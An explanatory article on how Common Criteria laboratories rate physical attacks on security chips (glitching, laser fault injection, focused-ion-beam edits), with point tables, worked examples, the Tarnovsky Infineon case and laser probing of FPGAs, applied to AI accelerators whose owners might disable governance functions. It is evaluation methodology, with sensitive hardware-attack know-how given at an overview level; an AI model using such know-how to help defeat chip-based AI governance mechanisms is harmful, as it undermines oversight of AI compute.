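# Attack-potential ratings for physical attacks on chips, and their use for AI accelerators

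## What is an attack-potential rating, and why do chips need one?

An attack-potential rating is a score for the effort that a specific attack on a security product requires. A laboratory calculates the score from how long the attack takes, how skilled the attackers must be, what they need to know about the design, how many copies of the product they use up, and what equipment they need. The total places the attack in a band, the highest of which is called Beyond High. Governments and the smartcard industry developed the method for bank cards, SIM cards and similar products, in which a single chip holds secret keys and an attacker can keep the chip and work on it for months. AI accelerators, the processors that train and run large AI models, may soon raise the same problem, because some proposals for governing AI depend on functions inside the chip that its owner might want to disable.

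Chips need a rating of this kind because none of them is tamper-proof. In *Tamper Resistance*, Anderson and Kuhn (1996) surveyed attacks on smartcards and other security processors, including Clipper, a US government encryption chip. Its makers wrote a classified algorithm and a device key into tiny links of amorphous silicon, a material they chose to make microscopy harder. From published electron micrographs of the links, Anderson and Kuhn concluded that "given enough effort" someone could recover the secrets by slicing the chip into sections. They had also heard on good authority that at least one US chipmaker reverse engineered Clipper soon after its launch. Anderson and Kuhn themselves exposed the working processor of an ordinary smartcard with a knife, fuming nitric acid and acetone. Everything they needed cost 30 dollars in a pharmacy. Both chips can be opened, so a buyer needs to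 know how much more effort one takes than the other.

### Three families of physical attack

Engineers sort physical attacks by how deep the attacker goes into the package.

A non-invasive attack leaves the package closed and works through the chip's ordinary contacts or by measuring the chip from outside. Glitching is one example. Many security processors contain a loop that sends a stretch of memory out through the serial port, byte by byte, until a counter reaches zero. The attacker feeds in a clock pulse much shorter than normal, or changes the supply voltage very briefly, just as the processor checks or lowers the counter. Some transistors fail to settle in time, so the processor executes a wrong instruction and the loop continues past its proper end, sending out the rest of the memory, which may include the keys. Nobody can predict which glitch will work on which chip, but Anderson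 and Kuhn thought a systematic search fairly simple.

In a semi-invasive attack, the attacker opens the package and exposes the silicon, but makes no electrical contact with the circuit and cuts none of it. The usual tool is a laser. *Implementation Attacks on High-Security Devices*, Herbst's lecture on how evaluation laboratories work, describes how a laboratory attacks a chip from the back. The laboratory first grinds the silicon down, for example from 925 micrometres to 50, because at full thickness it absorbs the whole beam. It then fires short pulses at a chosen spot to disrupt a computation. An older, cruder attack used focused ultraviolet light. In several early microcontrollers, the cell that locks the memory was so far from the memory that an attacker could erase only the lock. Anderson and Kuhn classed this as a physical attack in general, since the semi-invasive category only came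 into use later.

In an invasive attack, the attacker reaches the chip's wiring and can place fine needles on its internal bus to read data while the processor runs. A focused ion beam (FIB) machine is a more powerful tool. It cuts and deposits material at nanometre scale, so its operator can cut one track and add another. Herbst describes laboratories using it to disable light sensors and protective shields, and to build contact points for the needles. In 1996 such a machine cost several million dollars, but attackers on a low budget could already rent time on one.

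Invasive attacks don't always take more resources than non-invasive ones. The acid bath that begins many invasive attacks costs almost nothing, while Herbst mentions non-invasive work that requires more than five million recordings of a chip's emissions. An attack's family is therefore a poor guide to the resources it takes, so someone has to estimate them case by case.

### How a Common Criteria evaluation runs

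This estimate is part of a larger evaluation under Common Criteria (CC), the international standard (ISO/IEC 15408) that laboratories use to test the security claims of IT products. Governments recognise each other's CC results. The standard's current edition, Common Criteria (2022), defines attack potential as a "measure of the effort needed to exploit a vulnerability" in a target of evaluation.

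The target of evaluation (TOE) is the exact set of hardware, firmware and software under test, possibly with its manuals. It can be much smaller than the product a customer buys. Herbst gives the example of Qualcomm's Snapdragon 855, a large phone chip, where the TOE is only the secure processing unit. This unit is a self-contained block with its own start-up code, and it acts as the chip's root of trust (the small part that holds the keys and is used to verify the rest). An accelerator that contains a secure block would look much the same to a laboratory.

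Two documents set out what the TOE must do. A protection profile states the security needs for a type of product without assuming a particular design, and groups of buyers can use one to tell the market what they want. A security target covers one product. In it, the developer describes the threats, the assumptions about the product's surroundings and the claimed security functions, and may declare that these conform to a protection profile. The security target for the Qualcomm block contains 36 functional requirements. One requires the block to resist physical manipulation and probing by responding automatically.

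The evaluation laboratory then attacks the product, with far more help than a criminal would get. The developer hands over design documents, source code where the claimed level requires it, and samples with the package already open or with extra test functions. From these and from the rules of the national scheme the laboratory drafts a test plan, and it settles the plan with the certification body, the authority that supervises it (in Germany, the Federal Office for Information Security). It tries its attacks, rates the ones that succeed and writes everything up in an evaluation technical report. The developer may dispute a rating. Under the European rules, ENISA's *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025), the certification body makes the final decision if the parties cannot agree. (ENISA is the European Union's cybersecurity agency.)

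A successful attack disqualifies a product only if the attack's rating falls within the range that the developer claimed the product would withstand. Herbst lists several ways to respond in that case: discuss the matter with the developer, rewrite the user guidance to make an optional countermeasure compulsory, change the product, or lower the claim. The certification body can issue the certificate once no disqualifying attack remains.

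A certified chip may therefore have known, working attacks against it. The standard uses the term "residual vulnerability" for a weakness that only an attacker with more attack potential than the developer planned for could exploit. The certificate also covers only what the security target covers. In Herbst's test plan for the Qualcomm block, the laboratory attacks the encryption, hashing and random-number functions, but not the elliptic-curve operations, the network interfaces, or the 5G and AI features of the surrounding chip. The introduction to Common Criteria warns buyers that an evaluation has meaning only in the context of the properties and methods it involved. A reader who sees "certified" on an accelerator's data sheet would need to check which parts were evaluated and what attack potential the evaluation considered.

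### The five AVA_VAN levels

The AVA_VAN level claimed in a product's security target defines the attacker that the product must withstand. The five levels are grades of vulnerability analysis. At higher levels, the laboratory searches more thoroughly for vulnerabilities and the product must withstand a stronger attacker.

| Level | The laboratory's search | Attack potential the product must resist |
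|---|---|---|
| AVA_VAN.1 | Survey of publicly known vulnerabilities | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.2 | Independent analysis using design documents | Basic |
| AVA_VAN.3 | Focused analysis, which adds source code or circuit designs | Enhanced-Basic |
| AVA_VAN.4 | Methodical analysis | Moderate |
| AVA_VAN.5 | Advanced methodical analysis | High |

People often quote the evaluation assurance level (EAL) instead, but the AVA_VAN level is the relevant one for physical attacks. An EAL covers design documents, development practice and functional testing as well as vulnerability analysis, and EAL4 by itself requires only AVA_VAN.3. The Qualcomm block is certified at EAL4 with vulnerability analysis raised to AVA_VAN.5, as is usual for chips that must withstand attackers who have physical possession of them. Boswell, the technical manager of a British laboratory, observed in *Building Technical Attacks into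 Common Criteria Evaluations* (2012) that EAL4 may not mean quite the same thing for a smartcard as for a larger product.

A product's certificate gives little information about attacks above the level it claims. FMV, the defence agency that represents Sweden in the Common Criteria arrangement, tells evaluators to report residual vulnerabilities only in the next band up. It reasons that people typically won't think of attacks with very high requirements as potential vulnerabilities. In an AVA_VAN.2 evaluation, the laboratory therefore reports weaknesses that an Enhanced-Basic attacker could use and may leave out those that require a stronger attacker. At AVA_VAN.5, the next band up is Beyond High, which has no upper limit, so it includes both attacks just past the threshold and attacks that only a national laboratory could manage.

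### Where the ratings came from

Before anyone added up points, people sorted attackers. Anderson and Kuhn report a scheme from a 1991 article on IBM's security products, with three classes:

- Class I, clever outsiders, are often very intelligent but know too little about the system and have only moderately sophisticated equipment. They tend to use a weakness that already exists.
- Class II, knowledgeable insiders, have specialised training and experience, potential access to most of the system, and often very good instruments.
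- Class III, funded organisations, can assemble teams of specialists with great resources behind them, analyse the system in depth and design their own attacks. They may hire class II people.

The three classes are still useful vocabulary, but Anderson and Kuhn's own cases don't fit them neatly. Students, who are class I on any reading, had gained access to professional equipment through their course projects, and a pay-TV pirate can use a class III tool by renting an ion beam. A scheme that scores skill and equipment separately can rate a student using a rented machine, who is hard to place in any one of the three classes.

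Boswell's family tree of Common Criteria runs through government documents and does not include IBM's classes. It starts with the US Orange Book of 1985, followed by the national schemes that Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and others set up around 1987, the joint European criteria known as ITSEC in 1991, Canadian and American criteria in 1993, and the first version of Common Criteria in 1996. ITSEC matters most here because smartcard evaluation began under it, and because it already graded security mechanisms as basic, medium or high by the expertise, opportunity and resources an attacker would need to defeat them.

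The points come from the Common Evaluation Methodology (CEM), the companion volume that tells laboratories how to carry out an evaluation. Common Criteria's *Common Methodology for Information Technology Security Evaluation* (1999) already had a table with five factors (time, expertise, knowledge of the target of evaluation (TOE), access to it, and equipment), and evaluators scored each factor twice, once for identifying a vulnerability and once for exploiting it. The document justifies the split with two examples. An expert might need months to find a flaw and then publish a simple method for exploiting it on the Internet, whereas another flaw might be common knowledge and still take enormous time and resources to exploit. The document also states openly that the point values, which were not based on measurements, were chosen so that the totals would agree with the existing evaluation levels.

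This early table suited computer systems better than chips. "Access" meant the time an intruder spent near the product, since a longer stay was thought to raise the risk of detection. An attacker who already has the smartcard runs no such risk, and the 1999 text told evaluators to ignore the factor.

Smartcard makers, laboratories and certification bodies filled the gap with rules of their own. They worked through an industry group, the International Security Certification Initiative, and the hardware-attacks subgroup of the Joint Interpretation Library (JIL), the body of shared guidance that European certification authorities maintain. They redefined "access" as the number of samples the attacker needs. They also kept the distinction between finding an attack and repeating it, which later editions of the general CEM dropped. ENISA explains that people who use certificates to manage risk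 want to know how much effort an attack takes to demonstrate, and separately how much it takes once a script is on the Internet. The Common Criteria bodies published the rules as a supporting document, one edition of which is Common Criteria's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2013). By then the rules were in wide use. Boswell counted over 500 smartcard certificates in 2012, far more than in any other product category.

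The rules have kept changing because each new technique alters what laboratories have to try. Boswell lists techniques that shifted expectations, from ion-beam edits and probing, through power analysis, light, electromagnetic measurement and lasers from the back of the chip, to attacks with two lasers at once. The latest scheme to use the rules is the EUCC, the European Union's certification scheme based on Common Criteria. The European Commission adopted an EUCC edition of the JIL smartcard method in January 2024. ENISA's page for the document, *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards* (2024), now lists a second version, dated 16 December 2025, as the applicable one.

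### Governance mechanisms, and the owner as attacker

A governance mechanism is a function in or beside an AI accelerator that reports on the chip's use or restricts it. It might give signed evidence of the chip's location, meter its computing, or limit its performance until a valid licence arrives. Governments or manufacturers would want such a function to work, but the chip sits in the data centre of its owner, who may want it to fail. Pay-TV broadcasters had a similar problem with their subscribers. Anderson and Kuhn describe early cards that arrived with every channel enabled, after which the broadcaster sent signals to switch off the channels that the subscriber had not paid for. Subscribers put tape over the contact that supplied the card's programming voltage, so the signals had no effect and they could cancel the subscription and keep watching. Bank cards are less comparable, because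 the rightful holder mostly wants the keys to stay secret and a thief has only until the bank blocks the card. Anderson and Kuhn write that the critical question is always whether the opponent can get unsupervised access to the device, and that fairly simple protection may be enough if he cannot. The owner of a few thousand accelerators has that access by default, has spare chips to ruin while practising, and can take as long as he likes unless somebody comes to inspect.

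## How are the points for an attack added up?

Under the JIL smartcard method, a laboratory gives an attack points for up to six factors, once for finding the attack and once for repeating it on another chip, and adds up the points. A product reaches a given AVA_VAN level only if the laboratory finds no workable attack whose total is below that level's threshold. The method assumes an attacker similar to an owner with spare chips, no supervision and no deadline.

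The rules exist in several editions. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) made version 2 of the EUCC document applicable to certifications that start on or after 29 December 2025, while certifications already under way may continue with an earlier version. Each certification report has to list the versions that the laboratory used. The points and definitions here come from ENISA's draft of version 2, dated February 2025. ENISA warned that the draft could still change during adoption, so anyone rating a real product should use the final text of 16 December 2025. Large differences are unlikely, because the draft's change log lists only clearer rules on access to the most closely held design information and a reference to another document, and the points for time and expertise match those in the JIL edition of February 2024, from which version 2 derives.

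### Two phases, one total

The identification phase covers all the work of devising an attack and showing once that it succeeds, including building any special equipment. ENISA assumes that this phase ends with a script that describes the attack step by step. In the exploitation phase, a different attacker follows the script on another copy of the product. For a laser attack, the script gives the spot to hit and the moment to fire, so the second attacker doesn't have to search for them. The second attacker may also need less skill. For example, they may only have to measure a delay, whereas the first attacker had to reverse engineer the chip from recordings of its power consumption.

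The laboratory can score an attack without completing every part of it. If an experiment reveals a few bytes of a key, the laboratory works out how an attacker would get the rest, perhaps by more measurements or by trying all the remaining combinations. It can stop testing once it has clearly reached something the product should protect and the full attack is realistic. Evaluators often estimate the exploitation phase instead of performing it, and they record their reasons. An attack may have several steps, such as disconnecting a sensor and then disturbing the processor. The laboratory tests each step but gives the whole attack one score per phase.

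ENISA adds the points for the two phases together because a complete attack includes both. However, an attack with 20 points for identification and 11 for exploitation has the same total as one with 11 and 20, although the first becomes far more dangerous once somebody publishes the script. The laboratory's evaluation technical report shows the points for each phase, but the public certification report doesn't have to. The European Commission requires the public report to state the AVA_VAN level, not the scores for individual attacks.

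ENISA describes full sharing of the script as a worst case, since rival criminal groups may keep their methods to themselves. The assumption is realistic for someone who owns thousands of identical chips, because they only have to share the script with their staff.

The rating of an attack can also fall over the years, even if the chip doesn't change. At first, the time and expertise spent developing a new kind of attack count towards identification. The certification body later sets a date after which laboratories stop counting that development work, and the authorities harmonise this date across the scheme.

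### The table of points

The laboratory picks one level for each factor in each phase. The last column gives the sum for an attack that needs the same level in both phases.

| Factor | Level | Identification | Exploitation | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Under one hour | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under one day | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| | Under one week | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | Under one month | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| | Over one month | 5 | 8 | 13 |
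| | Over four months (by extrapolation only) | 6 | 10 | 16 |
| | Not practical | * | * | * |
| Expertise | Layman | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Proficient | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Expert | 5 | 4 | 9 |
| | Multiple Expert | 7 | 6 | 13 |
| Knowledge of the TOE | Public | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Restricted | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| | Sensitive | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| | Critical | 6 | 5 | 11 |
| | Critical+ | 9 | * | * |
| | Not practical | * | * | * |
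| Access to the TOE | Under 10 samples | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Under 30 samples | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Under 100 samples | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| | Over 100 samples | 3 | 6 | 9 |
| | Not practical | * | * | * |
| Equipment | None | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | Standard | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| | Specialized | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| | Bespoke | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| | Multiple Bespoke | 7 | 8 | 15 |
| Open samples, or samples with known secrets | Public, or not required | 0 | n/a | 0 |
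| | Restricted | 2 | n/a | 2 |
| | Sensitive | 5 | n/a | 5 |
| | Critical | 9 | n/a | 9 |
| | Not practical (known secrets only) | * | n/a | * |

An asterisk means that the attack could not be useful to any attacker. If any factor has an asterisk, the attack is rated High, whatever its scores on the other factors.

Time, samples and equipment get more points in exploitation than in identification, while high expertise and secret knowledge get more in identification. ENISA doesn't derive these weights, but their effect is reasonable. An attack that takes more than a month on every chip gets 8 points for time, whereas a search of the same length that is needed only once gets 5.

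### Elapsed time

The laboratory scores the time the shortest successful attack path would take, which may differ from the time the laboratory spent. ENISA puts the AVA_VAN.5 testing of a new chip at about three person-months and thinks an evaluator is unlikely to attack a product for longer than three months. A laboratory can therefore use the "more than four months" row only by extrapolating. It needs measurements or analysis from which it can calculate how the time grows for the product as configured, and neither intuition nor a lucky success is enough. If the developer disputes a well-founded extrapolation, the laboratory has to run extra tests, and these may not replace other attacks in its plan.

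How long an attack can take and still be practical depends on the secret. In one ENISA example, a card holds only its own keys, and an online system deactivates them within days of a reported loss. An attack that takes a week is not practical in that case, because the keys are useless by the time the attacker has them. In another, the card holds keys that the whole system shares, and an attack may be worthwhile even if it takes a year. If a laboratory needs a general limit, ENISA suggests three to five years, roughly the time after which issuers replace a generation of cards.

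### Expertise

A layman has no particular expertise. A proficient attacker has basic knowledge of the security features of such products, and can follow an existing procedure and adjust its parameters as a manual describes. An expert has deep knowledge of the algorithms and hardware involved, and can turn a newly published paper into an attack, invent a new technique, or redesign an established one to get past a specific countermeasure.

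People can also reach either level through skill with tools alone. Someone who can run off-the-shelf equipment from its manual is proficient. Someone who can operate complex tools that no manual fully explains is an expert. ENISA gives the example of a focused ion beam station's operator, who counts as an expert even if the attack itself is simple and well documented.

When an attack needs several kinds of skill, the laboratory normally counts only the highest level. It can use the Multiple Expert level in very specific cases, where the attack needs experts from strictly different fields, such as cryptography and hardware manipulation. The score should reflect how hard the whole attack would be for people outside the laboratory, so the laboratory has to disregard its own advantages, such as a polished procedure from an earlier evaluation of a similar chip.

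### Knowledge of the design

Points for knowledge depend on how well the developer guards the information. The technical content doesn't matter in itself: a circuit description copied largely from a public design is Public or at most Restricted, while another developer's equivalent file may be Critical. There are five levels below "not practical":

- Public information is easy for anyone to obtain, for instance on the Internet, or the developer gives it to any customer.
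- Restricted information stays under the developer's control and goes to other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement.
- Sensitive information is available only to particular teams inside the developer's organisation, on IT systems whose security an evaluator has examined. Outsiders get it only if they strictly need it and have signed a specific contract.
- Critical information is available only to teams with a strict need to know, in physically secure premises with systems that detect and prevent attacks. Outsiders may get access under a specific contract, but the developer keeps control of the information.
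- Critical+ information is known to a few individuals. The developer may not share it outside without consulting the certification body, and an evaluator can usually review it only on the developer's premises.

ENISA justifies the last level by how engineers design modern chips. The design data fill huge databases that may be unreadable without the developer's own tools. A thief would therefore need a lot of time to extract anything useful and would probably be caught, even with an insider's help. Information counts as not practical to obtain if it exists only on highly secured IT systems at sites with Critical or Critical+ protection.

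The Sensitive and Critical levels require an audit of the sites where the developer keeps the information, including those of subcontractors such as the company that makes the masks for the chip. Disclosing the information to the laboratory and the certification body during the evaluation doesn't lower its level.

Points for knowledge of the chip mostly arise in identification. The script normally includes everything the second attacker has to know, so ENISA regards it as unusual for exploitation to require Sensitive or Critical information. Critical+ has an asterisk in the exploitation column because an attack that required such information for every chip would be impractical.

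### Samples

An attacker may need more than one chip because the attack succeeds only on some chips, destroys several before it succeeds, or combines information from several copies. ENISA assumes that the attacker buys or otherwise obtains the chips and can then work on them without a time limit.

The number at which an attack stops being practical depends on *n*, the estimated number of products that the manufacturer will build. For identification, the limit is the smaller of 2,000 and

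*n* / (1 + (log *n*)²), rounded down.

For exploitation, it is the smaller of 500 and

*n* / (1 + (log *n*)³), rounded down.

ENISA's example is a product with 20,000 units, for which it gives limits of 1,025 and 248. The document doesn't name the base of the logarithm, but only base 10 produces these figures. The logarithm of 20,000 is then about 4.301, its square is 18.5 and its cube 79.6, and dividing 20,000 by 19.5 and by 80.6 gives the two limits. The same calculation for other production runs shows where the fixed caps apply:

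| Units built | Formula, identification | Limit, identification | Formula, exploitation | Limit, exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 35 | 35 |
| 20,000 | 1,025 | 1,025 | 248 | 248 |
| 1,000,000 | 27,027 | 2,000 | 4,608 | 500 |

The caps apply from roughly 45,000 units for identification and 53,000 for exploitation, and production beyond those numbers makes no difference. A small production run can change the rating substantially. An identification phase that uses up 150 chips earns 3 points if the manufacturer builds a million of them, but if it builds only 1,000, the same attack is not practical and the product gets a High rating against it.

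ENISA tells laboratories to consider the cost of samples as well as their number, but the points in the table depend only on the number, so ruining fifty bank cards adds as many points as ruining fifty accelerators.

### Equipment

The main test for equipment is its purchase price, new or refurbished. Tools that cost up to 10,000 euros are Standard, those between 10,000 and 200,000 euros are Specialized, and those above 200,000 euros are Bespoke. The price is that of each instrument or workstation, not of the attack as a whole. ENISA also publishes a list of typical tools:

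| Level | Examples |
|---|---|
| Standard | PC, high-end graphics card, low-end oscilloscope, electrical glitching station, ultraviolet or flash light |
| Specialized | High-end laser station, micro-probing station, acids and solvents for opening packages, electromagnetic fault-injection station, low-end focused ion beam |
| Bespoke | High-end focused ion beam, high-end scanning electron microscope, atomic force microscope, chip reverse-engineering workstation |

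Equipment can be Bespoke because of its price, because it has to be specially made, or because the seller controls who may buy it. A laboratory may reconsider that label if attackers can rent the machine. ENISA gives focused ion beams as an example of Bespoke equipment in its general definition, but puts low-end models under Specialized in its list of tools. Two laboratories could therefore differ by 4 points over the same step if only one of them judged that a low-end model was enough.

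When an attack uses several tools, only the highest level counts, with two exceptions. Different types of bespoke equipment for separate steps count as Multiple Bespoke. Clearly different specialized test benches for separate steps count together as Bespoke. Benches for measuring a chip's emissions and for injecting faults are normally too similar to count as Bespoke, so the laboratory adds a single point instead.

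Software can also count as equipment. If attackers had to develop a complex analysis program that nobody sells, the laboratory can either rate the program as Bespoke or count the time and expertise spent developing it. The laboratory cannot count the program again in exploitation, because the second attacker receives it ready to use.

### Open samples and the lower of two totals

Many attacks begin with a long search. An evaluator who wants to disturb a chip with light has to find the right beam width, frequency, energy, position and moment. A well-designed product may permanently disable itself when it detects an attack, so each failed attempt can use up a chip. Laboratories save time by finding the weak spots on an open sample before they attack the real product. An open sample can run any test software and may let the evaluator switch off protections in the firmware. It has the same circuit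 as the product, since results from a different circuit might not apply.

A sample with known secrets is less powerful. The laboratory knows or sets the sample's key, so it can check whether the key bits it recovers are correct. Some attacks, such as template attacks, depend on having such a sample. In a template attack, the attacker first records the emissions of a chip with a known key to learn how they vary with the data, then uses that knowledge to attack a chip whose key is unknown.

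A real attacker would have to steal such samples or persuade an insider to supply them, so the laboratory adds points for how well the developer protects them. Under ENISA's levels for open samples, Public samples are not controlled, and Restricted samples may go to other organisations under a non-disclosure agreement. Sensitive samples are few and leave the developer only under a specific contract, for use in a secure environment. Critical samples never leave the developer's organisation. Similar levels apply to known secrets, and ENISA lists the signing keys for firmware updates as an example of a Critical secret. A secret is impractical to learn if even the developer cannot know it, as with a key that a chip generates internally and never releases.

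The laboratory then calculates two totals. The first is for an attacker who has only the product on sale. The second is for the attack as the laboratory carried it out, and it includes the points for the special samples. The lower total is the rating, since an attacker would take the easier route.

In an invented example, an expert with bespoke equipment and public information attacks the product on sale. Identification takes over a month and 50 chips, which gives 5 points for time, 5 for expertise, 2 for samples and 5 for equipment. Exploitation takes under a week and only a few chips, which gives 4, 4, 0 and 6 points in the same order. The total is 31. With an open sample, identification takes under a month and fewer than 10 chips, which lowers the total by 4 points to 27. If the open samples are Sensitive, the laboratory adds 5 points to reach 32, so the lower total of 31 stands. If they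 are only Restricted, it adds 2 points, and the rating drops to 29. The same chip therefore falls short of AVA_VAN.5 if its developer has controlled the test samples less carefully.

ENISA expects the two totals to be close and requires further analysis if they are not. The one exception to the lower-total rule is that the attack rates as "not practical" if it would be impractical without the special samples, the samples are not public, and the developer formally asserts that users cannot reach the same function on chips in the field.

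The developer also has to consider sibling products, ENISA's term for products already on the market that share features with the one under evaluation but have fewer protections or more functions. An attacker could practise on a sibling instead of stealing an open sample, so its availability can lower the points. If anyone can buy the sibling but no outsider knows that it could be used this way, the level is Restricted.

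Keys that authorise the loading of new software can affect the score in the same way. If an attack depends on loading a malicious program, the laboratory scores either the effort of breaking the loading mechanism or the protection of those keys. If the security target and the product guidance don't describe how the developer manages the keys, the laboratory treats the keys as Public and gives no points for them.

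### Extra points for the package

If the developer declares the package to be part of the target of evaluation, the laboratory adds points to the samples factor for the effort of getting through it: none for low effort, 1 in identification and 2 in exploitation for medium effort, and 2 in identification and 4 in exploitation for high effort. These points cover all the work of preparing the package, so the laboratory may not also add points for the time or equipment that work takes.

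Low effort means that ordinary etching, mechanical work or rewiring is enough, as with most smartcards and standard plastic packages. Medium effort means a relatively high risk of destroying the chip, for example because it sits under a glued circuit board or a passive wire mesh. High effort requires several experts and rare, custom-made tools, for example because two chips are glued together and cannot work separately, or because the chip monitors a mesh for damage.

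A package can add at most 6 points. ENISA gives the example of a simple laser attack that scores 18 on a bare chip, 21 in a medium package and 24 in a hard one. A difficult package can therefore move an attack up a band, but it can't make a weak chip strong. ENISA also admits that laboratories have less practice assessing packages than measuring emissions or injecting faults, and that countries have not yet agreed on which methods of removing a package count as standard.

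### From the total to a pass or a fail

The total falls into one of five bands, and each AVA_VAN level has a minimum:

| Total | The product resists attackers of | Lowest acceptable band for |
|---|---|---|
| 0–15 | No rating | – |
| 16–20 | Basic attack potential | AVA_VAN.1 and AVA_VAN.2 |
| 21–24 | Enhanced-Basic | AVA_VAN.3 |
| 25–30 | Moderate | AVA_VAN.4 |
| 31 and above | High | AVA_VAN.5 |

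The names refer to the strongest attacker the product can withstand. If the lowest-scoring attack on a chip totals 27 points, an attacker of Moderate potential cannot carry it out, but one of High potential can. An attack that totals 31 or more is rated Beyond High, meaning even an attacker of High potential cannot carry it out.

The lowest-scoring workable attack decides the result, because totals for different attacks are never averaged. Raising one attack from 31 points to 40 doesn't change the result if another still scores 29. AVA_VAN.5 requires at least 31 points, so a chip whose lowest total is 30 fails by one point. That point could depend on whether the laboratory finds that identification takes 30 chips or 29.

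ENISA also expects an attack that requires bespoke tools to be rated at least Moderate. The table usually gives this result anyway. An expert with a bespoke tool in both phases has 20 points, and the total rises to 27 if identification takes under a month and exploitation under a week. If each phase takes less than a day, the total is only 24, one point short of Moderate. A laboratory would then have to review its scores, because ENISA gives no formula for adding the missing point.

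Under ENISA's general rule, the laboratory gives no exploitation points for an attack that reads a class key, which is a secret that all chips of a type share. Once an attacker has read the key from one chip, the script contains it, so nobody has to attack a second chip.

This makes a High rating very hard to reach. An extraction might require experts in several fields, several kinds of bespoke equipment, more than four months and more than 100 chips. If the attackers need only public information and the package is not part of the evaluation, the total is 7 + 7 + 6 + 3 = 23, which is Enhanced-Basic. Even if the laboratory raised the rating to Moderate because of the bespoke tools, the chip would fail AVA_VAN.5. If the attackers also needed Critical design information, the total would be 29, which is still below High. It would reach High, at 32, only if they needed Critical+ information. Unless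 some part of the attack is impractical, a chip with an extractable class key can therefore reach the top level only if its design stays secret. Device keys differ from chip to chip, so the attacker has to repeat the physical work for each one, and the exploitation points count in full.

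## What do known invasive attacks score?

Under the JIL smartcard method, changing a single assumption about an attack with a focused ion beam (FIB) can move its score by several bands. In an invented example, an expert with a high-end FIB takes more than a month to find the attack, using fewer than ten chips and only public information. Identification scores 5 points each for time, expertise and equipment, for a subtotal of 15. Another expert then repeats the attack on a new chip in under a week, which scores 4 for time, 4 for expertise and 6 for equipment, for a subtotal of 14. The total of 29 is rated Moderate, so the chip would pass at AVA_VAN.4 and fail at AVA_VAN.5.

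Each row below changes one thing about this attack and leaves the rest as it was.

| Change | Identification | Exploitation | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15 | 14 | 29 | Moderate |
| Both phases need experts in several fields | 17 | 16 | 33 | High |
| Identification uses up 50 chips | 17 | 14 | 31 | High |
| Identification needs Restricted information | 17 | 14 | 31 | High |
| Identification takes over four months (extrapolated) | 16 | 14 | 30 | Moderate |
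| Exploitation takes under a day | 15 | 13 | 28 | Moderate |
| A low-end FIB is enough | 13 | 12 | 25 | Moderate |
| The secret is a class key | 15 | 0 | 15 | No rating |

The chip is two points short of AVA_VAN.5. It would gain them if the attack couldn't be found without a document that the developer shares only under a non-disclosure agreement. A company that buys accelerators by the thousand may well have signed such an agreement already, in which case the requirement would be no real obstacle to it. A search that takes a year instead of six weeks adds only one point.

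Requiring experts in several fields adds the most points. If only finding the attack required them, and one expert could repeat it from the script, the total would be 31 instead of 33.

### The class key and the bespoke tool

Two of ENISA's rules conflict in the last row of the table. Without exploitation points, the attack scores too low even for AVA_VAN.1, but its bespoke tool should put it at Moderate or above. ENISA doesn't say which rule prevails.

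The expectation about bespoke tools makes sense when every attacker needs the machine, since few people have access to one, but with a class key only the first attacker needs it. The class-key rule therefore seems the better guide to the danger, although a certification body would have to decide.

The chip fails AVA_VAN.5 under either rule. At AVA_VAN.4 and below, it passes if the laboratory raises the rating to Moderate and fails if the 15 points stand. Anyone writing a requirement below AVA_VAN.5 for a chip with a class key would have to specify which rule applies.

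### A protected security chip

Published attacks rarely come with a score. The scores given here for real attacks are estimates based on the resources the attackers reported. No laboratory or certification body issued them, and they are ranges where a factor is uncertain.

In February 2010 Christopher Tarnovsky, who ran the small security firm Flylogic, told the Black Hat conference in Washington that he could read any data stored in an Infineon chip of the SLE 66PE family. The family included chips for satellite TV equipment and the Xbox 360, as well as Infineon's version of the Trusted Platform Module (TPM), the chip that guards encryption keys in many PCs. The chips had serious defences, including light sensors and a wire mesh that disabled the chip if an attacker broke the mesh. In his slides, *Deconstructing a 'Secure' Processor* (2010), Tarnovsky also told attackers to expect encrypted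 memories and at least four layers of metal wiring.

Reports differ on how long the attack took. According to Redmond Magazine's *Black Hat* (2010), Tarnovsky spent six months on the project, which would have cost about 200,000 dollars commercially, and could then get into another chip in six or seven hours. *Researcher Cracks Security Of Widely Used Computer Chip* (Wilson, 2010) reports about nine months of work, with electron microscope time priced at 350 dollars an hour. Tarnovsky told Wilson that he had gone through many chips and needles, and that most of the delay came from learning how to do it.

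Exploitation is the easier phase to score. It takes less than a day (3 points), an expert (4) and a FIB (6), so it earns 13. For identification, the uncertain factors are these:

- Time earns 5 or 6 points. The project lasted longer than four months, but a laboratory would estimate the shortest path for someone who already had the skills.
- Expertise earns 5, or 7 if the laboratory treats circuit editing and reverse engineering as separate fields.
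- Samples earn between 0 and 3, because "many chips" could mean nine or several hundred.
- Equipment earns 5, or 7 if the FIB and the electron microscope count as different bespoke tools for separate steps.

Identification therefore scores 15 to 23 points, bringing the whole attack to 28 to 36. One expert, one bespoke tool, more than four months and 50 ruined chips would give a total of 31, the minimum for AVA_VAN.5. With 20 ruined chips, the total would be 30. The attack might score lower today if certification bodies now treat the technique as established.

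Infineon replied that it had known such an attack was possible. One of its vice presidents told CBS News, in *PC Security Chip Hacked*, that "the risk is manageable, and you are just attacking one computer". That is true if the key is unique to the device. If a pay-TV operator or console maker used the same secret in every chip, extracting it once would expose it for all of them, and only the 15 to 23 points for identification would count.

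### Laser attacks through the back of the chip

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the customer configures after buying it. The configuration file is often valuable, so customers encrypt it and the FPGA decrypts it at start-up. Researchers from the Technische Universität Berlin defeated this protection in two ways with laser microscopes, which chipmakers use to find defects. The two attacks are a useful comparison because they need much the same kind of laboratory as a FIB attack, although they aren't strictly invasive, since nobody cuts or touches the circuit.

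In *On the Power of Optical Contactless Probing* (2017), Tajik, Lohrke and colleagues used a laser to observe signals in a running FPGA. The target was a Xilinx Kintex 7, according to lecture slides from TU Graz (2021). The attack gave access to the configuration data after the chip had decrypted it, so the attackers didn't need the key.

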